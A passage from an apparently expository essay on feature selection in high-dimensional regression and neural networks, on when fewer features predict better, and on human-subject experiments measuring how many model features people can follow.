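The need for the irrepresentable condition is thus a weakness of one method. According to *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013), there is no fundamental reason why selection in general should need it, but there are two limits that no method can substantially improve on. There must be at least as many samples as true features, and each true weight must be larger than some multiple of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. Even if the features are completely uncorrelated, a smaller weight can't be distinguished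 from noise. Going from 200 samples to 800 only halves the smallest detectable weight, so a gene with a real but weak effect may be missed by any study that a hospital could afford.

### Correlated features

Strong correlation between features makes weights hard to read even with plenty of samples. Suppose a dataset contains the same blood test twice, and the outcome depends on it with a weight of 1. The weights (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.7) all give the same predictions for every patient. Ridge regression gives (0.5, 0.5), because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares. With ten copies, each gets a weight of 0.1. A chart that ranks features by weight would then place all ten below an unrelated feature with a weight of 0.3, although the blood test matters more than three times as much.

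Van Ness and Udell give this dampening as a reason for selecting features. It is probably common in their heart-failure data, because when a patient has only one reading of a blood test, the test's latest value, mean, minimum and maximum are four features with the same number.

The lasso penalizes all the splits above equally, because the absolute values of the weights in each split sum to 1. Zou and Hastie prove that any split between identical features is an equally good solution as long as the signs agree. If two features are nearly identical, the lasso tends to keep the one that fits the training data slightly better and drop the other. The choice between two genes with a correlation of 0.99 may then depend on measurement noise in a few patients, which is one reason gene lists can change from study to study.

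Selection removes the dampening for the remaining feature, whose weight is now 1 instead of 0.5, but it creates a new way to misread the model. A biologist who sees a gene missing from the list may conclude that it has nothing to do with the disease, when it was merely redundant. The full model at least gives both genes some weight. Van Ness and Udell's argument therefore works well for a doctor who wants to know how much a blood test counts, but poorly for a biologist who wants to know which genes are involved. A modeller can limit the damage by listing, next to each selected feature, the dropped features that correlate strongly with it.

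Zou and Hastie's remedy is the elastic net, which adds the ridge penalty to the lasso's and minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i - \sum_{j=1}^{p} x_{ij} w_j\Big)^2 + \lambda_1\sum_{j=1}^{p}|w_j| + \lambda_2\sum_{j=1}^{p} w_j^2.$$

(They then multiply the weights by $1 + \lambda_2$, because the two penalties together shrink them too much.) The absolute values still produce exact zeros, while the squares push similar features towards equal weights. Zou and Hastie prove that, before this final rescaling, the gap between the weights of two selected features with the same sign is at most proportional to

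$$\frac{\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}}{\lambda_2},$$

where $\rho$ is their correlation. At a correlation of 0.99, the largest possible gap is about a seventh of what it is at 0.5. The elastic net can also keep more features than there are samples, as it did with the leukaemia data, where the lasso could have kept 38 genes at most.

They tested this on simulated data with 40 features and 50 training samples. Fifteen of the features were true, in three groups of five near-copies, and the other 25 were noise. Over 50 datasets, the lasso kept a median of 11 features, so in a typical dataset it missed at least four of the true ones. The elastic net kept a median of 16, which is about the right number, but the count does not show whether they were the right features.

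The drawback of the elastic net is a longer list of features. It also doesn't remove the dampening, since five near-copies of a feature still share the weight of one effect. To judge how much the effect matters, a reader has to recognise the group and add up its weights.

Group selection makes the groups explicit. The modeller first sorts the features into groups, such as genes that take part in the same biological process. The group lasso then uses the penalty

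$$\lambda \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{j \in g} w_j^2},$$

sometimes with an adjustment for the size of each group. The square root gives the penalty a sharp corner where all of a group's weights are zero, so a whole group leaves the model together. Inside a group it behaves much like ridge: for two copies of a feature, (0.5, 0.5) costs about 0.71 and (1, 0) costs 1.

This would suit the heart-failure data well, because selection would keep or drop all six features of a blood test together. But someone must supply the groups, which is easy for six summaries of one test and much harder for 20,000 genes, many of which take part in several processes.

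### If many features matter

So far the true model has been sparse, and the difficulty was finding it. When the true model is dense, a sparse model is misleading in a different way, because no short list of features is correct. If the true weights in the first example are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), the lasso's answer of (0, 0, 1) omits two features that matter and overstates the weight of the third.

One of Zou and Hastie's simulations had 20 training samples and eight features, all with a true weight of 0.85. The lasso kept a median of six features, so a reader of the typical model would have dismissed two that were as important as the others. Ridge also predicted better than the lasso in this case. When only three of the eight features had an effect, the lasso predicted better than ridge, but it kept a median of five features, so the typical model included at least two irrelevant ones.

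Ridge also biases the weights, because its solution is always a weighted sum of the training samples. In the first example, its solution (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) is one third of (1, 0, 1) plus one third of (0, 1, 1). If the true weights are (0, 0, 1), ridge wrongly assigns an effect to the first two features. With 38 patients, ridge can vary its weights in only 38 independent directions, however many genes there are, and the true weights may not be a combination of them.

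The mathematics therefore supports a narrower claim than the one about genomics. When features outnumber samples, a linear model's weights can be interpreted meaningfully only if some restriction singles out one model. That restriction can be sparsity or ridge's preference for small weights, and knowledge of how features group together can contribute to another. Sparsity is more practical because it leaves a short list of features, whereas ridge leaves 20,000 weights, which are unique but too many for a doctor to read. Whether the short list is correct depends on whether only a few features matter, which is usually impossible to determine from so few samples.

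### Selection in neural networks

The weights of a neural network are not unique even with unlimited data. Du, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Nonparametric Statistics Approach to Feature Selection in Deep Neural Networks* that multiplying the first layer's weights by any invertible matrix doesn't change the network's output if the rest of the model reverses the multiplication. But a feature whose first-layer weights are all zero still has all-zero weights afterward, so the set of features that the model uses is well defined. This makes feature selection more valuable to a reader in a network than in a linear model, since the list of features is one of the few things in the network with a definite meaning.

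Proving that a method finds the right list of features is harder. Du and colleagues point out that earlier methods train the network and select features together by gradient descent, which improves the weights in small steps and can stop at a suboptimal solution. This makes strong guarantees difficult to obtain, including for the gates in DyS.

Their own method does not need a trained network to select features. In the simplest case, in which the features are independent and Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, it works as follows:

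1. For each pair of different features, average $y\,x_j x_k$ over the samples. For each single feature, average $y\,(x_j^2 - 1)$.
2. Put the averages in a table with p rows and p columns. Apart from noise, the row of an irrelevant feature contains only zeros.
3. Calculate the table's leading eigenvectors, the directions that account for most of its content, and keep the features with large entries in them.

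If the outcome is the product $x_1 x_2$, the average for that pair is 1, so the method finds both features. DyS misses this case because it fits single-feature curves first. But if the outcome is simply $x_1$, which a single-feature curve would capture, every average is zero and the method finds nothing. Du and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the outcome has curvature in every direction that affects it.

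The basic method needs a number of samples proportional to $p^2$. For 20,000 genes, $p^2$ is 400 million. If a faster screening step first discards most of the features, the requirement falls to the order of $s \log p$, as for the lasso, but the proof assumes Gaussian features. For other data, the modeller has to know or estimate the joint distribution of all the features, which is hard with few samples.

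In *Minimal Sufficient Representations for Self-interpretable Deep Neural Networks*, Tan, Liu and Lin (2026) place a square matrix between the features and the network. Each column of the matrix corresponds to one feature, and each row defines a weighted combination of features that the network receives as an input. Group-lasso penalties on the columns remove features, and those on the rows remove combinations. Tan, Liu and Lin prove that the method selects correctly even if the number of features grows exponentially with a power of the sample size.

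Tan and colleagues criticise earlier sparse methods for assuming that a few features have strong effects. They argue that in practice single effects are often weak and features act jointly, so sparse methods may miss them. Their matrix partly helps, because a feature stays in the model if its weights across all the combinations are large enough together. But their theorem still requires every relevant feature to exceed a minimum strength, which rises with the number of parameters in the smallest adequate network. The theorem would probably not cover an outcome that depends on thousands of genes, each with a tiny effect.

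## Theory: when fewer features should predict new data better

Fitting a model requires estimating a weight for every feature it keeps, and every estimate contains some error. This is the main mathematical reason to expect a smaller model to predict better on new samples from the same source. The gain from dropping features depends on the number of samples and on how much the dropped features contributed.

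For ordinary least-squares regression there is an exact formula. Suppose that the p features are independent and Gaussian with variance 1, and that the outcome is a weighted sum of them plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Even the true weights would give a mean squared error of $\sigma^2$ on new samples, because nobody can predict the noise. Estimating the weights from n samples adds, on average,

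$$\sigma^2\,\frac{p}{n-p-1}.$$

Each weight has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/(n-p-1)$, so the p weights together add $p\sigma^2/(n-p-1)$ to the expected squared error on new data. With 100 samples, this extra error is 0.11σ² for 10 features and 4.2σ² for 80.

The gap shrinks quickly as the number of samples grows. With 1,000 samples, the same two models have extra errors of 0.01σ² and 0.09σ². A linear regression with 2,410 features and 537,836 patients, the size of Van Ness and Udell's heart-failure data, would have an extra error of less than 0.005σ². On data that large, dropping features can barely improve a linear model's accuracy for new patients from the same hospitals.

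Dropping a useful feature also has a price. Statisticians call the error from estimating weights variance, and the error from leaving out part of the true relationship bias. Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, give a formula that includes both. A dropped feature with weight $\beta_j$ acts as additional noise of variance $\beta_j^2$. It follows that removing one feature from a model that otherwise contains everything relevant lowers the expected error if

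$$\beta_j^2 < \frac{\sigma^2}{n-p-1}.$$

With 100 samples, this means dropping weights below 0.11σ from a model with 10 features, and below 0.23σ from one with 80.

The table shows the extra error in two cases, both with 100 samples and 80 features whose squared weights sum to σ². In the first, only ten features have nonzero weights, and the modeller knows which ten. In the second, all 80 features have weights of equal size, and the modeller keeps any ten.

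| Model | Ten features hold the signal | All 80 matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| No features (predict the average) | 1.00σ² | 1.00σ² |
| 10 features, least squares | 0.11σ² | 1.09σ² |
| 80 features, least squares | 4.21σ² | 4.21σ² |
| 80 features, ridge with the best penalty (approximate) | 0.55σ² | 0.55σ² |

When only a few features predict the outcome and we know which ones, a model using just those features predicts new data much better than the full model with all 80. When all 80 features matter equally, the ten-feature model does slightly worse than predicting the average for everyone. Ridge regression removes most of the full model's extra error without dropping any features.

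### Double descent

As p approaches n, the extra error of least squares grows without limit, but it falls again as p increases beyond n. Researchers call this double descent and know it mainly from neural networks, although *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) traces it to work three decades older and demonstrates it in a linear model. Double descent is a serious objection to the idea that a model with more features than samples must predict badly.

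Suppose that the modeller takes the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, the one that ridge approaches as its penalty weakens. Belkin and colleagues' formula then gives an extra error of

$$\|\beta\|^2\left(1-\frac{n}{p}\right) + \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{p-n-1},$$

where $\|\beta\|^2$ is the sum of the squared true weights. With 100 samples and 1,000 features, the noise term is 0.11σ², the same as for ten features. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, explain why it falls: with more features available, the model can fit the same outcomes with smaller weights.

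But the other term is $0.9\|\beta\|^2$, so the model loses 90% of the signal. This is because, as with ridge, its weights can vary in only as many directions as there are samples, which is 100 out of 1,000. For independent features, the loss is the same whether the signal comes from one feature or is spread across all 1,000. If $\|\beta\|^2 = \sigma^2$, the total extra error is 1.01σ², so the model does no better than predicting the average.

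Belkin and colleagues compare choosing features by a known ranking with choosing them at random. Their example has 40 samples, a noise variance of 0.04, and 100 features whose squared weights shrink as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, scaled to sum to 1. By their formula, the model with all 100 features has a total error of 0.67, compared with 1.04 for predicting the average. If the modeller knows the ranking and keeps the top 14 features, the error falls to 0.12, but 14 features picked at random give an error of about 1.4. Selection can therefore still help despite double descent, but a modeller who can't tell strong features from weak ones may do better to keep them all.

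Adding features helps most when they all reflect a few hidden factors, which makes them correlated. For example, suppose each gene's activity equals that of a shared biological pathway plus independent measurement noise, both with variance 1. One gene leaves half of the pathway's variation unexplained, ten genes leave an eleventh, and 1,000 genes leave about a thousandth. Hastie and colleagues show that in models of this type the error can keep falling as p grows far beyond n. *Double Descent* (2024) describes the phenomenon as one of underfitting, because error falls the second time when the added features approximate the truth better.

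A sparse model can also predict well here. Bratsberg, Thoresen and Goeman (2025), in *Bad estimation, good prediction*, study the lasso on data with a few hidden factors, where nearly all of the true weights may be non-zero, and prove an upper bound on its prediction error that falls as the number of features grows. If the features are genes in a pathway, any few of them carry much of the information in the others, so the model loses little by leaving the others out. In a small example with six features and two hidden factors, the lasso predicted better than the elastic net, although its weights were further from the true ones.

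*The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compares dense and sparse exact fits in models that price financial assets. The sparse fit did better than the dense one only when the number of features was very large.

### Choosing features is a form of fitting

The ten-feature model in the table had an extra error of only 0.11σ² because the modeller knew which ten to keep. In practice, modellers usually choose features using the same data they use to estimate the weights. With 100 patients and 20,000 genes that are all unrelated to the outcome, the most strongly correlated gene will have a correlation of about 0.4 with the outcome by chance. It will appear to explain about 15% of the variation in outcome between these patients, but it will explain none of the variation in new patients.

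Ryan Tibshirani (2014), in *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, measures this cost in degrees of freedom, the effective number of parameters that a method uses. They are defined by how closely the model's predictions $\hat{y}_i$ follow the noise in the training outcomes $y_i$:

$$\mathrm{df} = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i).$$

Least squares with ten features fixed in advance has ten degrees of freedom. Each additional degree of freedom adds 2σ² to the expected gap between the squared error on the training outcomes and the squared error on fresh outcomes for the same samples.

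In one of Tibshirani's simulations, with 20 samples and ten correlated features, a search for the best subset kept just under three features on average but used about nine degrees of freedom. With 100 samples, 100 independent features and no signal, the search used as many as 48 degrees of freedom in addition to one for each of the roughly 32 features selected.

Strong signals reduce the extra degrees of freedom that the search uses, provided that the list is the right length. When ten features had true weights eight times the size of the noise, choosing ten added almost no degrees of freedom, because the search found the same ten every time. Choosing only five added more than 30, because many sets of five fit about equally well. A modeller who cuts a list from ten features to five to make it easier to read may therefore get a model that fits the noise more closely.

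The lasso's degrees of freedom equal the average number of features it selects, because shrinking the weights exactly offsets the degrees of freedom added by searching for features. A modeller who then refits the selected features by ordinary least squares to undo the shrinkage loses this advantage.

For selection from thousands of features, *A note on the minimax risk of sparse linear regression* (2024) gives the smallest worst-case error that any method can achieve. If k of p features matter, it is about

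$$\frac{2\sigma^2 k \log(p/k)}{n}$$

when n is much larger than $k \log p$. For ten genes among 20,000 and 1,000 patients, this comes to 0.15σ², about 15 times the cost of estimating the weights of ten genes known in advance. Least squares would have the same extra error with about 130 features fixed beforehand. The ten-gene model is still far simpler than one with 20,000 genes, but it behaves less like a model with ten parameters than like one with 130. (If the modeller selects the genes before setting test patients aside, the test score hides this cost as well.)

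### Data from another source

More samples reduce the estimation error, but they do not help if the new hospital differs from the old one. The new hospital may not measure a feature, may record it in other units, or may use the same code for a different condition. If each feature has a 2% chance of such a problem, independently of the others, the chance of at least one problem is 18% for ten features and 64% for fifty.

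Short lists have the clearest advantage when a missing measurement stops the model from running at all. If a problem only distorts a value, a longer list can soften the damage. Suppose each feature independently has a 2% chance of a problem that raises its value by 1. If every weight is 0.1 in a ten-feature model and 0.02 in a fifty-feature model, the average shift in the prediction is 0.02 for both. The fifty-feature model goes wrong more often, but usually by less, and its mean squared shift is about a third as large.

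Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove a result that favours sparse models for a different reason. They consider yes-or-no outcomes that depend on at most k of the p features, and rules that also use at most k. Given enough training samples, any such rule that classifies all of them correctly will probably also do well in a new place, as long as the features that the rule uses or the outcome depends on have the same joint distribution in both places. All other features can change arbitrarily. For k = 10 and p = 2,410, this means that at most 20 features have to keep the same joint distribution. The number of training samples needed grows with $k \log p$.

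The theorem doesn't identify those features. Aaronson and colleagues give an example in which the outcome equals one feature, $x_1$, and another feature, $x_2$, is 0 throughout training. A rule that predicts $x_1$ when $x_2 = 0$ and the opposite of $x_1$ when $x_2 = 1$ fits the training data perfectly. On new data where $x_2$ is always 1, the rule is always wrong. Allowing only one feature would exclude this rule, but not a rule based on a third feature that happened to equal $x_1$ in training.

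They also tried the idea on census data. They trained lasso-penalised logistic regressions to predict whether Californians earned more than $50,000, then tested them on Texans. The data had 711 columns because each possible answer to a question such as place of birth gets its own column. The accuracies give equal weight to the groups above and below the income threshold.

| Columns used (average) | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
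|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Californian data alone gives no reason to prefer a model with 102 columns to one with 702, but the smaller model does almost ten percentage points better in Texas. Aaronson and colleagues found that the denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. A likely example is whether a person was born in California.

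However, the denser models came from weakening the penalty, which lets the weights grow as well as adding columns. At the weakest settings, the number of columns rose only from 701 to 702, while accuracy in Texas fell from 79.0% to 77.3%. A ridge model with all 711 columns might have avoided much of the loss of accuracy, but the study did not include one.

### Features that keep their meaning

A single unstable feature can do more harm than many stable ones. The following example adapts one from Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*. A model estimates the severity of an infection from the patient's exposure to bacteria, which is a cause of the severity, and from the antibiotic dose, which is a consequence of it. All values are differences from a typical patient's, and in every hospital

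$$\text{severity} = \text{exposure} + \text{noise},$$

where the noise has variance 1. In hospital A, exposure has variance 1 and doctors adjust the dose to the severity they see, so the dose equals the severity plus noise of variance 1/4. In hospital B, exposure has variance 2 and every patient gets the standard dose, which counts as 0. The table shows the mean squared error of three models trained in hospital A.

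| Features | Error in hospital A | Error in hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Dose | 0.22 | 3.00 |
| Exposure and dose | 0.20 | 2.28 |

An algorithm that selects the single most accurate feature in hospital A chooses the dose, which gives the worst of the three models in hospital B. Suppose instead that fifty independent, stable causes replace exposure. With 1,000 training patients, estimating fifty weights would add about 0.05 to the error in hospital A, and about 0.1 in hospital B if the variance of every cause doubled there. The fifty-feature model would still transfer far better than the model with only the dose.

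Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn this difference between causes and consequences into a selection method. They assume that the outcome depends on its direct causes in the same way everywhere, with the same noise, while the features themselves may vary freely. The method, called invariant causal prediction, needs data from several environments, such as hospitals:

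1. For every subset of the features, test whether a regression on that subset has the same weights and the same size of error in all hospitals.
2. Discard the subsets that fail the test.
3. Report only the features that appear in every remaining subset.

With data from both hospitals in the example, exposure alone passes because its weight and error are both 1 in each hospital. The two features together fail because their lowest possible error is 0.20 in hospital A and 1 in hospital B. Dose alone also fails, as does the empty subset, because severity varies more in hospital B. The method therefore returns exposure.

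If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a valid subset, the reported list contains only direct causes with a probability of at least 95%. This is because the full set of direct causes remains after step 2 with that probability, and when it does, any feature that is in every remaining subset must be a direct cause.

The list may leave out some causes, though. Had exposure varied equally in both hospitals, the empty subset would have passed and the method would have reported nothing. It also reports nothing when all the data come from one environment. That is sensible, because such data can't show which relationships are stable, but it leaves the modeller without a model. Testing every subset is also impractical for more than a few dozen features. As Arjovsky and colleagues point out, the test also fails if the noise in the outcome differs between hospitals, because the prediction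 errors then differ in size even with the right features. *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) replaces the accept-or-reject tests with a probability model that treats the stable set of features as an unknown to infer.

### When some causes are missing from the data

Keeping only causes is a good policy if the data contain all of them, which hospital records rarely do. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, examine an outcome with two causes, of which the modeller can observe only $C_2$:

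$$Y = C_1 + C_2 + \text{noise}, \qquad X = C_1 - C_2 + \text{noise}.$$

The feature X carries information about the missing cause $C_1$, although it does not cause the outcome. If both causes and both noise terms have variance 1, the best model with $C_2$ alone has an error of 2. The best model with both features predicts $1.5\,C_2 + 0.5X$ and has an error of 1.5.

Whether the extra feature, X, helps in a new hospital depends on what has changed there. If the missing cause is higher by 2 on average among the new patients, the error rises to 6 for the smaller, purely causal model, which leaves out X, but only to 2.5 for the model with X. If the hospital instead measures X less precisely, adding noise of variance 16, the error is 5.5 with X and still 2 without it. Neither model is better in both cases, which may partly explain why causal features have often failed to beat the full set in tests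 on real data.

Zuo and Wang therefore choose the features separately for each new environment. Their method uses several training environments to learn when X is reliable. It then needs only the new patients' features, not their outcomes. In the example, imprecise measurement would raise the variance of X from 3 to 19, which a modeller could notice before making any predictions.

They also show that this cannot always work. Suppose that X is higher by 2 on average in the new hospital and the features are otherwise unchanged. If the patients there have more of the missing cause, the modeller should keep X. But the laboratory may have calibrated its equipment differently, in which case X adds a constant error of 1 to every prediction and the modeller should drop or correct it. The feature values are the same in both cases, so the modeller has to ask the laboratory or wait for some outcomes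 to find out which is true.

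## Experiments with people: how many features they can follow

People predict an open model's output more accurately when the model has two features than when it has eight. This is the best experimental support for the claim that fewer features make a model easier to explain. But the same experiments found no sign that the two-feature model led to better decisions. Other experiments suggest that a reader's effort depends as much on what the features are and how they appear on screen as on how many there are.

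The claim is about domain experts, but almost all the participants were laypeople recruited online. They priced apartments, identified what was in photographs or treated imaginary aliens. A doctor knows far more than these participants about the features in a medical model, but may have less time to look at it.

### Two features against eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). Across four experiments, a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear regression. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, recording their hypotheses before they collected the data.

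The first experiment had 1,250 participants in five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight (those two plus bedrooms, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school). The model was either open, with its coefficients on the screen, or a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight features of every apartment, including the people whose model used only two.

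Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed both models to give the same advice, so that they could tell whether people were reacting to the length of the model or to the advice. They trained the two-feature model first, then kept its baseline and both coefficients in the larger model and fitted only the six new coefficients. They rounded all predictions to the nearest $100,000 and chose ordinary apartments for which the two rounded predictions agreed. For these apartments, every group with a model received the same advice, and only the presentation differed.

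After practising on ten apartments, each participant with a model did three things for each of 12 new ones:

1. Guess what the model would predict.
2. Look at the real prediction and rate their confidence in it.
3. Estimate the price themselves.

The first step measures simulatability. People with the open two-feature model made smaller errors than the other groups, as the researchers expected. Its coefficients were $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, numbers that many people can multiply in their heads. In a pilot for a later experiment, people who had seen this model price earlier apartments began to price new ones much as it did, before seeing its prediction.

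People who saw the open eight-feature model made the worst guesses, worse even than people who saw no coefficients. The researchers had not predicted this and found it only when they went back over the data, but it appeared in both of the first two experiments. The number of features may not be the only cause. In the eight-feature model, the total number of rooms had a negative weight because it is correlated with the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that this confused people. Eight uncorrelated features might have been easier to follow.

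The third step tested whether people used the model well. The model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by following it. They strayed from the open two-feature model about as far as from the eight-feature black box. In the first experiment they reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the open model on a five-point scale, but this made no visible difference to their estimates, and the gap in confidence was not significant in the second experiment. People with any of the four models priced ordinary apartments much better than people with none, but having a short and open model helped only with guessing its output.

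The two-feature model may have looked too crude to its users. They could see six facts about each apartment that it ignored, and nobody told them that adding those facts would barely change the predictions. I don't think this counts against the experiment, because a doctor who uses a ten-feature model and can also see the patient's full record is in much the same position.

### Catching a large error

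The last two apartments in the first experiment were chosen to test whether participants would notice a bad prediction. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms. Its two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction, far more than a sensible buyer would pay for them. Participants who could see the model's coefficients stayed closer to the inflated prediction than those with a black box, contrary to the common argument that users can see when an open model goes wrong. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten to resemble those in the rest of the country.

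The other trap, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was less extreme, and the distance from people's estimates to the model's prediction did not differ significantly between open models and black boxes.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, changed the order of events. Participants priced all 12 apartments before they knew that a model existed, and then revised their estimates after seeing its predictions. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice,

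$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. Someone who starts at $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.1 million and settles on $1 million has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight was no higher for the open two-feature model than for the eight-feature black box. But this time openness did no detectable harm on the unusual apartments.

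The fourth experiment, with 800 people, was meant to find out why. It used only two-feature models, and participants no longer guessed the model's prediction beforehand, because that guess might have influenced their later estimate. Half of them saw a red warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people with the open model again stayed closer to the bad prediction. When people saw the warning, the difference between open and black-box models was no longer significant.

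Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. People who are busy with the coefficients don't notice that the apartment is odd unless somebody points it out or they have already studied the apartment on its own.

The explanation fits the results, but "overload" seems a strong word for two coefficients. The formula may instead draw people's attention to bathrooms and floor area and away from the bedroom count, which the two-feature model does not use. If so, a shorter model would not solve the problem and might make it worse, since it leaves out more of what a careful person should check. The number of features had no strong effect on catching errors in the earlier experiments, so the researchers dropped the eight-feature models from the fourth. Their suggestions have little to do with the model's length: flagging unusual cases automatically, asking people for an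 estimate before they see the model's, and hiding the coefficients until someone asks for them.

### The cost of a longer explanation

Two features and eight are only two points on a scale. Other researchers varied length in smaller steps, though with explanations of other kinds.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave participants lists of if-then rules for recommending recipes to aliens or, in a parallel version, medicines. One rule might be that an alien who is grumpy on a rainy day wants dairy or vegetables. The researchers used aliens to stop people from relying on what they already knew, and wrote the rules by hand so that they could change one property of the rules at a time. Participants used the rules to work out a recommendation, check one, or decide whether a change in the alien's situation would make a recommendation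 right or wrong.

Each additional line of rules added only about one second to the time people took, so going from two lines to ten added eight or nine seconds. New concepts slowed people down more. A new concept is a term that the explanation defines and then uses, as when a list first states that "windy" means the alien is coughing or checking the news. Each one added about six seconds, so going from one to five added about 24. Repeating the same condition in several rules made no significant difference.

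People were also 8 to 13 seconds faster when a rule spelled out the definition each time instead of using the new term, even though this made the lines longer. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had already reported this preference for one complicated line over several simple ones, in earlier experiments that covered only the checking task.

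Participants' difficulty ratings mostly rose with their response times. This may be because the explanations were harder, or because online workers who finish sooner earn more per hour, as Lage and colleagues point out.

No change to the explanation had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder explanations by taking more time. The analysis also covered only 367 of the 900 recruits, mostly because the rest had failed the practice questions. For careful people who can already do the task, a longer explanation adds seconds to the response time without causing more mistakes. A doctor with a fixed ten minutes per patient cannot always take the extra time.

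If the result about new concepts carries over from rules to features, a model with eight familiar features could be quicker to use than one with five that need defining. In Van Ness and Udell's heart-failure data, for example, doctors would be familiar with the latest value of a blood test, but many would have to stop and think about the standard deviation of its readings. A penalty on the number of features is the same for both.

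### Eight, 16 or 32 concepts

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested longer lists. They studied a kind of explanation for image classifiers that adds up weights for things visible in the picture. A bed might add 4.2 points to the score for "bedroom", and a sofa might subtract 1.3. Existing methods used hundreds of concepts or more, and nobody had checked whether people could follow that many.

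The researchers recruited 125 people online and divided them into four groups. Three groups saw explanations with 8, 16 and 32 concepts respectively. For each of ten images, participants in these groups ticked the concepts they could see, and the software added up the scores for four possible scenes. Participants then chose the scene they thought the model had predicted. The fourth group saw example images instead of concepts.

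| Concepts | Median time per image | Concepts present that people recognised | Accuracy of the resulting prediction | Share of people who preferred this length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17.4 s | 71.7% | 64.8% | 28% |
| 16 | 27.5 s | 61.0% | 63.2% | 33% |
| 32 | 46.2 s | 56.8% | 63.6% | 21% |

With 32 concepts instead of eight, people took 2.7 times as long and missed more of what was in the picture, but accuracy hardly changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues calculated accuracy by taking the scene with the highest score, given the concepts each person had ticked, so it does not directly measure people's own judgement. Missing one concept, such as a cushion, probably changes the total less with 32 concepts than with eight, which could offset the larger number of misses. The group that saw only example images reached 60.0% in 11.6 seconds per image, so the concepts did not add much, however many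 were listed.

The last column comes from a separate question, in which people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts after seeing how often each length gave the right answer. Only 6% wanted 64, so Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32. The time and recognition figures don't support a threshold at 32, because recognition fell more between 8 and 16 than between 16 and 32, and nobody did the task with more than 32. I think the limit reflects the preferences of people with little knowledge of machine learning.

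Participants in this study also had to find each concept in a photograph. Users of a hospital model usually get the feature values in a table, so they don't risk overlooking a patient's age. The falling recognition rate matters more when a nurse has to enter every value by hand, because each extra field is another chance for error.

### Counting what people see

A feature can appear as a single bar or as a curve that changes direction ten times, but a feature count treats both as one. *COGAM* (Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues, 2020) proposed counting visual chunks instead. Turning points divide a curve into chunks, so a curve that falls, rises and falls again has two turning points and three chunks.

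COGAM is a type of GAM designed to be easy to read. It smooths some of the curves, turns others into straight lines and drops the least informative features. For the straight lines it replaces a whole graph with one bar, whose length is the slope. The mental effort of reading the result, which psychologists call cognitive load, is then supposed to be proportional to

$$C + \alpha L + \beta B,$$

where $C$ is the number of chunks in all the curves together, $L$ the number of straight-line graphs and $B$ the number of bars. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ compare a straight-line graph and a bar with one chunk of a curve.

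To estimate the weights, Abdul and colleagues asked 305 people to study an explanation of house prices until they could remember it. Each person saw one of 27 versions, with 4, 8 or 12 features. The time they took followed

$$\log(\text{time}) = 0.039\,C + 0.071\,L + 0.048\,B + \dots,$$

where the dots stand for a constant and adjustments for the person's age and accuracy of recall. Dividing by 0.039 gives $\alpha \approx 1.8$ and $\beta \approx 1.2$. (The paper prints 0.686 for $\beta$, which does not follow from this equation and looks more like the weight of a bar relative to a straight-line graph.)

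If the logarithm is natural, a bar adds about 5% to the reading time. The curves in the study averaged 3.4 chunks, so a typical curve adds about 14%, nearly as much as three bars. Going from four features to twelve would raise the reading time by about half if all of them are bars, but would almost triple it if all of them are curves. A modeller could reduce reading time as much by straightening curves as by dropping features.

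These figures are rough. The equation explains only about a third of the variation in logged reading time. The study also could not clearly separate the effect of the number of chunks from that of the number of curves, because nearly all the curves had a similar number of chunks. When Abdul and colleagues included both in the equation, adding a chunk without adding a curve appeared to make reading faster, which is hard to believe. Their data are decent evidence that curves take longer to read than bars, but offer little support for the idea that wiggly curves take longer than smooth ones.

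A second experiment, with 398 people, compared three explanations of house prices: a sparse linear model shown as bars, a full GAM shown as curves, and a COGAM in between. Each participant studied one explanation, tried to redraw parts of it from memory, and then answered questions about how the price would change if one feature changed. They could look at the explanation again while answering.

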